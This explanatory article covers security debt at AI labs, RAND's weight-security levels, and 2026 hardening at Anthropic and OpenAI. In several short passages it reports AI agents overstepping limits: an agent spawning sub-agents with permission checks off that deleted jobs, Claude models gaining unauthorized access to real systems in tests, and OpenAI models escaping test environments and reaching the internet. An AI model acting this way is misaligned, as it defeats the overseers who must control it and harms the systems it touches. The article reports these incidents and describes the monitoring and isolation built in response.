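# Security debt at AI labs and why strong protection is hard to add later

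## What security debt is and where AI labs stand

Security debt is protective work that an organization has left undone and will have to do later, when it will usually be harder and more expensive. Until then, the organization remains exposed. Almost every company has some security debt. It can be as small as a few former employees' accounts that were never closed, or as large as an entire network designed on the assumption that everyone inside the building can be trusted.

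The companies that build the most capable AI systems have an unusual security problem. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude, began as small research groups, with networks, code, access rights and habits suited to people who all know each other. They now hold models that foreign intelligence services have reason to steal, and they have kept hiring, training models and selling products the whole time. Engineers call it a retrofit when they add protection to systems already in use. Informed people disagree widely about how hard a retrofit is for a lab that cannot shut for two years to do the work.

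### Principal and interest

The idea of security debt comes from software. In a 1992 conference report on a program for managing investments, the programmer Ward Cunningham compared shipping hasty code to borrowing money. He argued that a little borrowing speeds a project up, as long as the programmers soon rewrite the code. If they don't, the time they lose to clumsy code is the interest. Programmers now call this technical debt.

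Security debt has the same two parts. The principal is the postponed work. Suppose a lab of thirty people keeps its trained models in one storage area that everybody can read, because everybody needs them and nobody has time to write access rules. At that point the principal is perhaps an afternoon's work.

Interest then builds up in two ways. First, while the rules are missing, an attacker can open the store with any employee's stolen password. Second, the repair grows from an afternoon's work into a project that needs a manager. Three years on, the lab has two thousand employees, and hundreds of scripts read from that storage area, some of them written by people who have since left. Closing it will break things, and nobody can list them beforehand.

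A rough formula keeps the parts separate. If a lab puts off a measure from month 0 to month T, then

cost of waiting = [R(T) − R(0)] + the sum, over each month t, of p(t) × L(t)

Here R(t) is what the lab gives up, in money and lost research, to install the measure in month t. p(t) is the chance that month of a theft the measure would have prevented, and L(t) is the harm such a theft would do. The lab must weigh these against what it would gain by putting its engineers on other work. Nobody can estimate these numbers confidently for an AI lab, but it helps to know which of them a disagreement is about. Someone who thinks R climbs steeply will want to start early, while someone who expects better tools to lower R may see reason to wait.

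### Where the comparison with debt fails

Unlike a loan, security debt has no due date known in advance, because attackers exploit it when it suits them. Whoever copies a model has every reason to keep quiet about it, so a lab could lose one without finding out. The lab also could not undo the loss, because it can't call back a copied file the way it can change a stolen password.

Unlike a borrower, a lab mostly doesn't know how much it owes. For example, for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic didn't apply its filters for dangerous biology questions to traffic from the outside firms that supply human feedback on its models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the company's report for security specialists, puts the traffic at about 133 million exchanges with some 50,000 people. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record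 of what they would have caught, which hid the size of the gap. The missing control was a safety filter rather than a control that protects the models themselves, and a later review of the surviving transcripts found no evidence of worrying misuse.

Another incident in the same report is a more typical case of security debt. An employee gave an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, an open-ended job on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the extra agents. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic learned of the extra agents from the deletion.

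Some of the debt may also be impossible to repay. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote a 2025 report on the security of American data centers, told TIME that dozens of sites could end up as stranded assets because no retrofit would bring them to the required level of security (*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*).

### What there is to protect, and two rules for protecting it

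The most valuable thing in an AI lab is the set of files that hold its model weights, the very large collection of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. These numbers contain everything the model has learned, so anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable machines. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news article, notes that thieves could use the model without some of its safety mechanisms and without any oversight from the company that made it.

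The harm from such a theft has grown as models have become more capable. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a significant threat to cryptographic systems. An adversary that stole these discoveries, or made them itself, could in theory read large amounts of sensitive Western data. In the formula, L has risen, and a state is presumably willing to spend more money on p as a result.

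Two design rules recur in nearly every plan for protecting weights. The older is least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. It gives each person or program only the access that its current task needs. A researcher who studies how a model answers medical questions may need to send it questions, but she doesn't need to copy the weights. If someone steals her password, the thief gets only the access she had.

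Zero trust is an approach to network security in which the system checks every request for access, wherever on the network it comes from. It checks who is making the request, from which device, and for what, and it repeats these checks later. Traditional company networks check people when they connect, then let them move about freely inside. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, made the term popular around 2010.

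Both rules are easy to follow on the first day but hard to adopt later, because somebody has to find out what every person and program actually uses before removing the rest.

### RAND's five levels

The scale most people now use for the protection of model weights comes from RAND, an American research institute with long ties to national security work. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, described 38 distinct ways to steal or misuse weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware. The report then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a lab at each level could probably stop.

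| Level | Attacker | RAND's sketch of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking services | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, and the help of a state |
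| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, and access built up over decades |

The steps between levels are uneven. Between SL3 and SL4, the attacker's budget and staff each grow tenfold, and the attacker gains legal cover and the power to intercept communications, which are hard to buy. Between SL4 and SL5, the budget grows a hundredfold. RAND is also more cautious about SL5 than about the lower levels. It says a lab at SL5 could *plausibly* claim to stop most such operations, but no one has shown that a company can do this while serving customers.

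### The position in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the National Security Council and has looked closely at how the two labs protect themselves, told the newspaper that neither lab is fully at SL3 and that SL3 is well below what defense against a country like China requires. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from earlier in 2026, had put the leading AI companies at roughly the same level.

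Anthropic disputed the account, saying that RAND carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection has some force, because much of what separates one level from the next is invisible from outside, such as who holds which permissions, how engineers have set up the storage, and whether anybody answers the alarms. But lack of access can lead an outsider to overrate a lab as well as underrate it. The dispute is also only about whether the company is above or below SL3. In its own publications, Anthropic agrees with its critics that it could not keep out a determined state.

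Anthropic published a Risk Report on 14 August 2026 that covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In an appendix on weight security, the company said its protections were aimed at cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders and states that string together novel zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, meets the standard needed to defend against these attackers.

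The mention of insiders matters for the disputed rating because RAND counts insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop. A lab that leaves out sophisticated insiders may therefore fall short of SL3 as well as SL4, depending on which insiders count as "sophisticated".

Anthropic uses its own scale, AI Safety Levels (ASL), which ties protective measures to what a model can do. ASL-3 is different from RAND's similarly named SL3. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It called the step precautionary, said the security half was meant to protect the model's weights from non-state threats, and warned that the first version would almost certainly have faults.

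States were already out of scope then, but for a different reason. According to the standard, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, state programs that specifically target the company were excluded because Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could do. Fifteen months later the exclusion was still there, but by Faisal's account the company now said that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Opus 4 or beyond. Anthropic now needed to do security work it had once considered unnecessary. This is a clear example of security debt, and the company built it up simply by making better models.

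The same post raises a harder problem about scope. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google own many of the machines on which AI labs run their models. An attack by their employees would have no state behind it, so the exclusion for state programs does not obviously cover it. If it doesn't, the lab has promised to defend against employees of the company that owns the machines it uses.

The weights do have some protection. The August report lists ten controls, and several apply the two rules directly. Two people must approve access to weights. People with powerful cloud accounts must verify their identity again every hour. The network rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations, and only approved programs may run.

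Another control caps how fast data can leave, so that files this large take a long time to steal. For example, a model of one trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in about 27 minutes over a line that carries ten gigabits per second, but would need eighteen and a half days under a cap of ten megabits per second, which gives the defenders some chance of noticing. It is hard to judge how well the ten controls work together, because Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them in the public version and, as ai.rud.is points out, did not say which six.

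Anthropic also expects the job to get harder, for three reasons. New computing capacity keeps arriving from suppliers whose own security varies, so there is more to defend and more to repair. Models are improving faster than defenses, which helps attackers. And as the company restricts legitimate access to its models' abilities, for instance by checking customers more strictly, stealing the models becomes more attractive. A lab that stayed at SL3 would therefore fall behind the threats it faces.

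The labs have begun to recruit from the intelligence services, as Constantin (2026) describes in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks they could do much more and that the government should require it.

### The question and four answers to it

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's view that stronger protection would involve cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly, and giving employees less access. She adds that these measures could slow model development. All three conflict with how the labs now work, and a company would have to introduce them while thousands of people carry on with their jobs. It is unclear whether an organization built for speed can reach SL4 or SL5 without stopping work,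 how long that would take, and how much research it would have to give up.

There are four main views on how labs should deal with security debt. Some people think a lab must plan years ahead, because secure buildings and trustworthy hardware take longer to put in place than any emergency will allow. Others believe a running lab can harden itself quickly once its leaders are committed to doing so. Anthropic, which published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) at the end of August, could provide an early test of this view. A third group would build a new, isolated environment for the weights and the most sensitive research instead of converting the old network. Others argue that postponing much of the spending can be rational, since strict security slows research now and the same protection may be cheaper to install later.

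## The view that protection must be planned years ahead

People who want labs to plan security years ahead worry about the measures that a lab can't finish by itself, such as a building that leaks no radio signals or a chip with protections in its circuits. They accept that a lab can do a lot of other security work quickly. For example, it can close old accounts in a day and issue hardware login keys in a few weeks.

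The most detailed version of this view comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit led since 2025 by Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner. It brings together engineers from AI labs, government security specialists and data center companies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the task force's requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They thank the head of information security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic, among others, but note that this doesn't imply agreement.

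The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to switch to Security Level 5 (SL5) within six months of deciding to, but doesn't ask them to work at that level now. The group calls this "optionality", meaning that a lab does the slow work in advance and leaves the decision open. An earlier mission statement, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gave a timeframe of three to six months.

### The argument from lead times

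The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. SL5 needs some things that a lab cannot produce alone, including secure buildings, new chip designs, vetted staff and trustworthy suppliers. Each takes a series of steps in a fixed order.
2. Once the need is urgent, extra money shortens these steps only a little.
3. The need may become urgent sooner than a lab could complete them.
4. Starting early costs little compared with running an extremely valuable model without protection.
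5. A lab should therefore start before it knows whether it will need SL5.

If a measure takes ℓ months and the lab waits for a warning that comes w months ahead, it will lack the measure for ℓ − w months after it is needed. With invented numbers, a chip feature that takes 36 months and a warning of six months leave a gap of 30 months. L, the harm from a theft in the formula for the cost of waiting, is highest during those months. Full protection also depends on the slowest measure, so a lab gains little by paying to finish a building a year sooner if the right chips arrive a year after it.

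Much therefore depends on how much warning a lab will get. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, the policy team lead at a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities said that such tests are commonly used to set thresholds that trigger security requirements. This works well for measures that a lab can install between a test result and the danger it warns of. For measures that take longer, the lab must set the threshold much lower or start without one.

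Thiergart and colleagues expect a lab to need strong protection when it is close to automating AI research, because a thief could then use the stolen model to build better ones. They note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and cite a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI might be one or two years from building its successor by itself. The Task Force aims to have SL5 available in 2028 or 2029, which could be late if AI reaches that point as soon as Amodei thinks it might.

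In his 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that a lab that started late on security would still be years from adequate protection when it was about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The lab could continue and expect China to steal the result, or stop until the security work was done and risk losing its lead. Aschenbrenner also thought that a lab could not get this level of security all at once, because building it takes trial and error. He expected a government to impose strict rules eventually, and argued that they would slow research much more if a lab had to adopt them suddenly than if it had tightened its practices gradually.

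He set an even earlier deadline for research secrets. A lab can secure next year's weights next year, since they don't exist yet, but it may already be discovering the methods that will produce them. If a rival learns a method today, no later measure will take it back, so w may already be zero for these secrets. A later RAND report supports the worry, noting that such insights are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, which makes them far harder to contain than weights.

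Sella Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, gives two reasons to doubt that competition will push labs to prepare. A company would suffer only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, thought that commercial incentives might get labs to SL3 and a few of them to SL4 (*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, 2024). He guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) accordingly treats lab security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

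### What is on the list, and why

Thiergart and colleagues chose the requirements in their draft by how long each would take to put in place. They wrote it as a supplement to the US government's standard catalog of security controls and left most ordinary controls for later versions. The draft may therefore omit a measure that is essential to SL5 if a lab could install it quickly.

The draft bases its building requirements on the rules for the rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken, windowless shell, and people must enter through a pair of interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind someone else. The rooms also need shielding, because computers give off faint radio signals from which a skilled eavesdropper can recover data. Racks that process protected weights need a further shield that weakens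 signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, across a wide range of frequencies.

Companies have good reason to decide early, because builders should install most of the room shielding during construction, and the surrounding layers of fences and controlled areas affect the choice of site and the layout. A company that has already filled a hall with running machines would probably have to move many of them before it could shield the walls.

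**Chips.** The draft calls for accelerators that can keep weights secret even from the computer they are plugged into. Chip designers have to include such features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, so buyers need to request them while the designers are still settling the architecture. Thiergart and colleagues warn that influence over chipmakers' plans "cannot be gained retroactively". A lab that asks after tapeout has to wait for the next generation of chips, however much money it has.

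This view seems right about any particular chip, but less so about the protection a lab wants from it. The draft mentions a way around one gap. Attackers might smuggle data out by combining operations that are individually permitted, and future chips could block this by checking the order of operations. A lab could instead run only larger bundles of operations that it has already checked for leaks. This needs no help from the chipmaker but probably takes more engineering. Some other protections with long lead times may have similar substitutes, at least partial ones.

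The lab assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter the most protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Candidates fill in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances, and the lab rescreens people at the top level every 13 months.

A lab can hire investigators fairly quickly, but private investigators may use only sources they can lawfully access. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against the strongest states. They suggest that labs may need classified contracts, information from the government or even new legal powers. These are slow to obtain for a different reason than chips are, because a lab can't make a legislature act by spending more.

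Labs must list their suppliers, assess them continuously, and write security terms into contracts that also bind the suppliers' subcontractors. An attacker who alters a chip in the factory can get around everything the lab later installs, so some checks must happen during design and manufacture.

The RAND (2024) study that defined the five security levels proposed that SL5 systems use only software that the lab wrote itself or got from an extremely reliable source. A lab could assign many engineers to replace outside code, but the new programs would lack the years of wide use in which people find and report flaws.

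**Networks and incoming data.** The list also includes a separate network with no outside connections, partly because it determines which buildings and machines a lab needs. Everything that enters the network must be screened too, since an attacker could plant material in training data that corrupts a model. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a screening method that works against sophisticated attackers. They ask labs to keep outside data in a holding area and fund research into better detection. Starting early makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee a result by any particular date.

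The draft explains why these things are slow more than how slow they are. It doesn't say how many months each requirement takes or give examples of projects where late money failed to help. The claim about money is convincing for chips, where the order of work is clear, but less certain for buildings, because a lab might lease a finished site from someone who started earlier.

### Would the experts build the same thing?

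A lab that plans years ahead has to know what it is planning for. RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and senior security staff at AI labs, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states' top-priority operations.

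If the optimists are right, most of the Task Force's list is unnecessary, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which Faisal puts at or just below SL3, would have little left to do. If the pessimists are right, a lab could build everything on the list and still lose its weights to a state determined to steal them. But the pessimists' claim covers only the few operations that such a state gives top priority. The buildings and chips on the list might still stop its more routine operations, which are the ones SL4 is meant to stop.

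The experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration or workplace culture. Some insisted that a lab could not secure its weights without cutting the number of people who can access them, perhaps to a few dozen. Others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The experts also disagreed about limiting how much data may leave the systems that hold weights. Supporters thought these limits would be highly effective and barely affect legitimate work, while opponents thought they would be ineffective and disruptive.

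They agreed overwhelmingly on the value of modern, well-run security infrastructure and on confidential computing. A lab can install much of that infrastructure without waiting for outsiders. Confidential computing, which keeps data secret from the machine's operator while in use, depends on chip features. This agreement is good support for the view that chips must be planned years ahead, but it doesn't support the same view about shielded rooms. However, RAND also thought confidential computing was feasible in the near term.

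The Task Force is itself unsure about some of the details. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels, whether protected machines need a separate rack, room or building, or whether a lab can meaningfully certify its own site. The choice of building rules also depends on whether the lab fears only theft or sabotage as well. A lab that builds before these questions are settled may follow the wrong specification and have to retrofit its new building.

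### The reply, and how far it goes

Nevo answers that developing the means of reaching SL5 does not oblige anyone to use them and doesn't by itself slow AI development. This addresses much of the experts' disagreement. A windowless room doesn't slow research until researchers have to work in it, so a lab can prepare one before deciding how much inconvenience is justified.

He also proposes building in stages. The government would first study what an SL5 data center requires and whether existing sites could be converted. It would then build small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. In an emergency, these could protect a model whose developers discovered how dangerous it was only after training it. Full-scale sites, costing tens of billions of dollars, would come afterwards. On a smaller scale, Thiergart's team is already prototyping mock SL5 data centers with leading labs, according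 to MATS, a research training program.

Staging helps because an early start is easier to justify when it costs less. Preparing is worthwhile if c < q × B, where c is its cost, q the chance that the lab will need the measure, and B the benefit of having it on time. If q is one in five, $50 million of design work and talks with chipmakers pays off if being ready is worth more than $250 million, which is easy to believe for a leading AI model. For a $20 billion site, being ready would have to be worth more than $100 billion. Uncertainty about whether the lab will need the measure can therefore make the site hard to justify while hardly affecting the case for the design work. RAND's advice is compatible with this. It says labs should generally complete one level before investing in the next, but if they must climb several levels within a few years, they should identify the slow measures and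 start those in parallel.

Keeping SL5 in reserve conflicts somewhat with Aschenbrenner's point about practice. A lab learns which rules break its research by making researchers follow them, and it can't do that with a system it has never switched on. Pilots would help only if people did real work in them, and that would slow some research. Vetting poses the same problem, because a lab that wants to switch within six months needs people who have already passed.

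In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) also accepted that some of the lead times are too long to meet. She said that there was no time to bring the supply chain to the United States or to work only with American citizens, and that government clearances were too slow for the industry. She proposed compensating controls, which are safeguards that make up for a missing one, and much simpler systems that give attackers fewer ways in. She judged the whole effort to be about three years late but still worth making. If compensating controls work well, a lab that starts late can recover more easily than the lead times alone would suggest. If they don't, labs have by her estimate already missed some important deadlines.

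## The view that a running lab can be hardened quickly

A lab that has missed the deadlines for chips and buildings can still improve its security a great deal with its current engineers. People who think a running lab can harden itself quickly argue that most of its security debt is ordinary. Engineers know how to close an unused account, block a connection or retire an old server, but other work has always taken priority. Faisal reports that Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what the labs say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity.

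A security team can't clear this debt alone. Only the engineers who run a service know which other systems it has to reach, so the security team must ask for their help, and the request waits behind features that customers want. Some repairs also need several teams at once. A request can wait for years without anybody deciding against it. The wait ends if the company's leaders put security first for a few months.

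Pausing other work also slows the growth of a lab's security debt. If a lab has D overdue security tasks, finishes r a month and creates g new ones a month, it will clear the backlog in D ÷ (r − g) months. A hypothetical lab with 1,200 overdue tasks would need ten years if it finished 60 a month while new products added 50. If it paused most new products, so that only 10 tasks appeared each month, the same staff would need two years. If it also moved enough engineers to security to finish 250 a month, it would need five months. The formula applies only to tasks that the lab's engineers can finish themselves, so it doesn't cover a missing chip feature.

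### Anthropic's effort in the spring of 2026

The best evidence for this view is the company-wide security effort that Anthropic described in its post of 31 August 2026. The effort began in early April, when the security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses. In the formula, g had overtaken r, and a lab never clears its backlog while that is true.

The team gave three reasons. Mythos, one of the company's most capable models, was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Employees were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that the existing access rules and monitoring couldn't handle. The company was adding infrastructure so fast that a security operation of fixed size would fall behind.

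Anthropic put the work ahead of everything else, including research where necessary. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on security and safeguards. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

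If all 150 engineers stayed for three months, together they did about 37 years of work, though not all of it went to security. Few security departments could find that much labor in a normal year. Microsoft has similarly halted ordinary development so its engineers could look for flaws.

In April Anthropic also froze all changes for about a month to its production reinforcement learning environments, the automatically scored tasks on which a model practices during training. The company was producing environments faster than it could check them, and had found problems that it blamed on an accumulation of messy code. During the freeze, engineers rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while the people who had made the environments tested and repaired them. They flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated these only after fixing them.

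The freeze mainly concerned training quality, but the debt was of the same kind as security debt, and in this case Anthropic gave a figure. Anthropic also admitted that some human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

### What the changes do to an intruder

Anthropic lists six kinds of change. In one, it reduced the number of accounts with standing access, meaning permission that stays in force all the time, to systems that contain weights or customer data. If a hacker tricks an employee into running malicious software and takes over her account, he can use her standing access whenever he likes. Without it, he has to request access, and a second employee may refuse. Anthropic made the same change to automated accounts, which are useful to a hacker because their activity doesn't look unusual even in the middle of the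 night.

Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. This makes it harder for malicious software to contact its operator for instructions and later send back stolen files, as it usually does. An attacker has to hide that traffic in a permitted connection, and even then faces the cap on outgoing data that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed in February.

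Internal services must also verify each other's identity before they communicate, which applies zero trust to software. Without this rule, a hacker who takes over the service that books meeting rooms may be able to request files from the one that stores models. The rule means he also needs credentials that the storage service will accept.

Anthropic also retired both old infrastructure configurations and shared internal services. An old configuration can keep a weak setting in place long after everyone has forgotten the reason for it. A shared service often holds permissions for every team that uses it, so one flaw in the service may give a hacker all of those permissions.

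The company also tightened the isolation around its computing jobs. A hacker who takes over one job must find a second flaw, in the isolation, to reach the underlying machine or other jobs on that machine. The same barrier hinders an AI model that tries to leave its test environment.

The sixth change lets staff see more of what happens on each machine, which helps only if somebody acts on the warning signs. It is most useful against a hacker with a valid password, whom many other controls can't distinguish from an employee.

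Several of these measures also work against holes that nobody has found. A default block on outbound traffic, for example, obstructs many routes, including some that no one has listed, whereas closing an old account removes only one. This partly answers the objection that a lab cannot remove security debt it can't measure. But someone must first find out which connections the lab's work needs, or the block will disrupt that work.

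### How much the effort achieved

Anthropic's account is self-reported and gives no measure of the remaining exposure. The company doesn't say how many accounts had standing access before and after, or what the exit criteria were. It also refers to "most teams" without saying whether the others had the hardest work.

At least five of the controls in Anthropic's August risk report, including two-person approval and the cap on outgoing data, were already in its February report. Anthropic had announced those two in May 2025, in an earlier round of hardening. The reports list types of control but not how widely each applies, so the spring effort may have extended them a good deal.

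However, Anthropic hardly changed which attackers it does not promise to stop. It had already excluded the same states and insiders in February, when it defined sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An employee who loses persistent access but can still request temporary access is therefore still excluded.

Anthropic's monitoring improved from a low base. In February an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code, its coding agent, produced for more than nine in ten employees. In mid-August, according to ai.rud.is, monitoring after the fact still missed some employees and some use of sensitive clusters. By the end of that month Anthropic had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its leading models.

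The spring effort missed the tests of what a model can do, called evaluations, especially those that outside firms run. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside firm's test environment was connected to the internet when it should not have been. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute, which is fair for its network. But it also says it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some risky tests live, but for most it only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards.

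Anthropic found the incidents after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Within about a month, Anthropic had built a detector that blocks escape attempts before the model can carry them out, moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation, and asked outside testers to check before every test that the environment is sealed.

Anthropic can evidently repair a known gap fast. The Next Web describes an even clearer case from April, in which a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including a preview version of Mythos. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took any weights. But the route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. A concentrated effort speeds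 up repairs much more reliably than it helps a lab notice gaps sooner.

The gaps that remain matter more against a strong attacker. Suppose a lab has n gaps and an attacker has a chance s of finding and using each one. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. If there are 100 gaps and s is 5% for a criminal group, a break-in is nearly certain. If the lab closes 90 of them, the group's chance falls to about 40%. But a state with an s of 30% still has a 97% chance of getting in through the remaining ten. These numbers are invented, and real gaps are not independent, but they show how a lab could clear nine-tenths of its security debt and become much safer from criminals while remaining an easy target for a state.

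### OpenAI in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI tightened its internal security in 2025. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI thinks it's being watched*, attributes the change to a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January. OpenAI said DeepSeek had copied its models by distillation, training a new model on an existing one's answers. The company restricted sensitive projects to selected staff, a practice it called "tenting". SiliconANGLE (2025) also describes fingerprint checks at sensitive labs, internal systems that refuse internet connections by default, and some infrastructure with no outside connection.

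A rival can collect a model's answers as an ordinary customer, so fingerprint checks would do little to prevent distillation. If DeepSeek's release did prompt the changes, OpenAI could have made many of them earlier and lacked only a reason to hurry, which fits this view. However, OpenAI had already used tenting for its o1 model, developed in 2024, so some of the tightening began before DeepSeek's release.

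A second round followed in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes several changes that match Anthropic's. The company removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced standing privileges and isolated risky jobs more strictly. It also designed its network controls so that an attacker who takes over one job can't reach the internet from it.

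OpenAI achieved much of this speed by stopping work. Right after the incident, it stopped running its leading models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a limited way to run code and reviewed the jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting to move to the new environment. Smaller training runs and product work continued, according to Fortune (2026). Stopping an unprotected job removes the exposure at once, but it delays the research until engineers have moved the job.

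The company reported high costs and delays to its most advanced research. It said its new monitoring required roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed in October after OpenAI had tightened security further and barred internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's report under the same headline (2026). By then, it was more than a year after reports that OpenAI's internal systems refused internet connections by default. The rule may have covered other systems, or somebody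 may have made an exception. Either way, OpenAI had adopted the right rule well before applying it everywhere it was needed.

### What would count as success

A modest version of this view is that a lab can clear most of its ordinary debt in months and firmly reach SL3. The events of 2026 make this plausible but don't prove it. In December, outside reviewers still placed both companies at or just below SL3, although hardening could make a lab much safer without moving it up a level.

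In a fair test, reviewers who can inspect the lab's permissions, settings and alarms would compare the lab before and after the effort. The modest version would be right if they found that a lab had moved from just below SL3 to clearly meeting it within a year, while most research continued. A bolder version is that determined engineers can make up for years of missed planning. To support that, a lab would have to reach SL4, which neither company claims to have done.

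The gains would also have to last. When 150 engineers return to product work, the lab finishes fewer security tasks and creates more new ones. Reviewers could count the accounts with standing access on the day the hardening effort ends and again six months later. If the number had risen most of the way back to its original level, the improvement would have been mostly temporary. AI agents that rewrite old code and test defenses continuously might let a smaller team maintain the gains.

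Attempted break-ins would be another way to check whether a lab's security had improved. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, published in September 2026, describes a break-in by three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India. RAND's sketch of an SL3 attack involves ten experienced professionals. Breaking into a company is not the same as reaching its weights, but a lab could hire several teams like these before and after a hardening effort and compare how far each one got. It could also publish how many serious gaps its own staff found and how many it learned of from outsiders. Anthropic has promised to say more about its security work in its next Risk Report.

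## The view that a new isolated environment is better than conversion

A large, old network has so many gaps that a lab can close most of them and still be an easy target for a state. Some people therefore think labs should leave most of the network roughly as it is, build a small isolated environment beside it, and move the most valuable models there.

A smaller system should have fewer gaps. In the earlier example, where a state had a 30% chance of using each gap, cutting the number of gaps from ten to two would lower its chance of getting in from 97% to 51%.

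A new environment also avoids much of the investigation involved in a retrofit. Nothing there has access at first, and people add permissions as their work requires them. If they forget one, a job fails and somebody complains, whereas the typical mistake on the old network is to leave access open without anyone noticing.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* calls for "differential security", which would start with the models that companies use internally. They are a sensible starting point because they are often a lab's most capable models and have no outside customers. The drawback is that anything left on the old network remains exposed, including customer data and the models that the public uses.

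### How the SL5 design works

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues contains a detailed plan for such an environment. Their SL5 Network is air-gapped, with no connection to any outside network. Employees would train, study and use the protected models there. Customers couldn't reach it, so a lab would have to run its commercial models elsewhere. That may matter less to a lab close to automating AI research, which might earn more from using a model in-house than from selling access to it.

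The network can cover several sites, including offices in cities such as San Francisco. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices made by different suppliers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. All equipment is wired, and the protected rooms have no cameras, microphones or video calls.

This network contains the weight enclaves, small isolated areas that are the only places allowed to hold the protected weights. They contain the systems that train, fine-tune and run models or examine their internal workings. Each enclave is in a single building, and no network line connects two enclaves directly.

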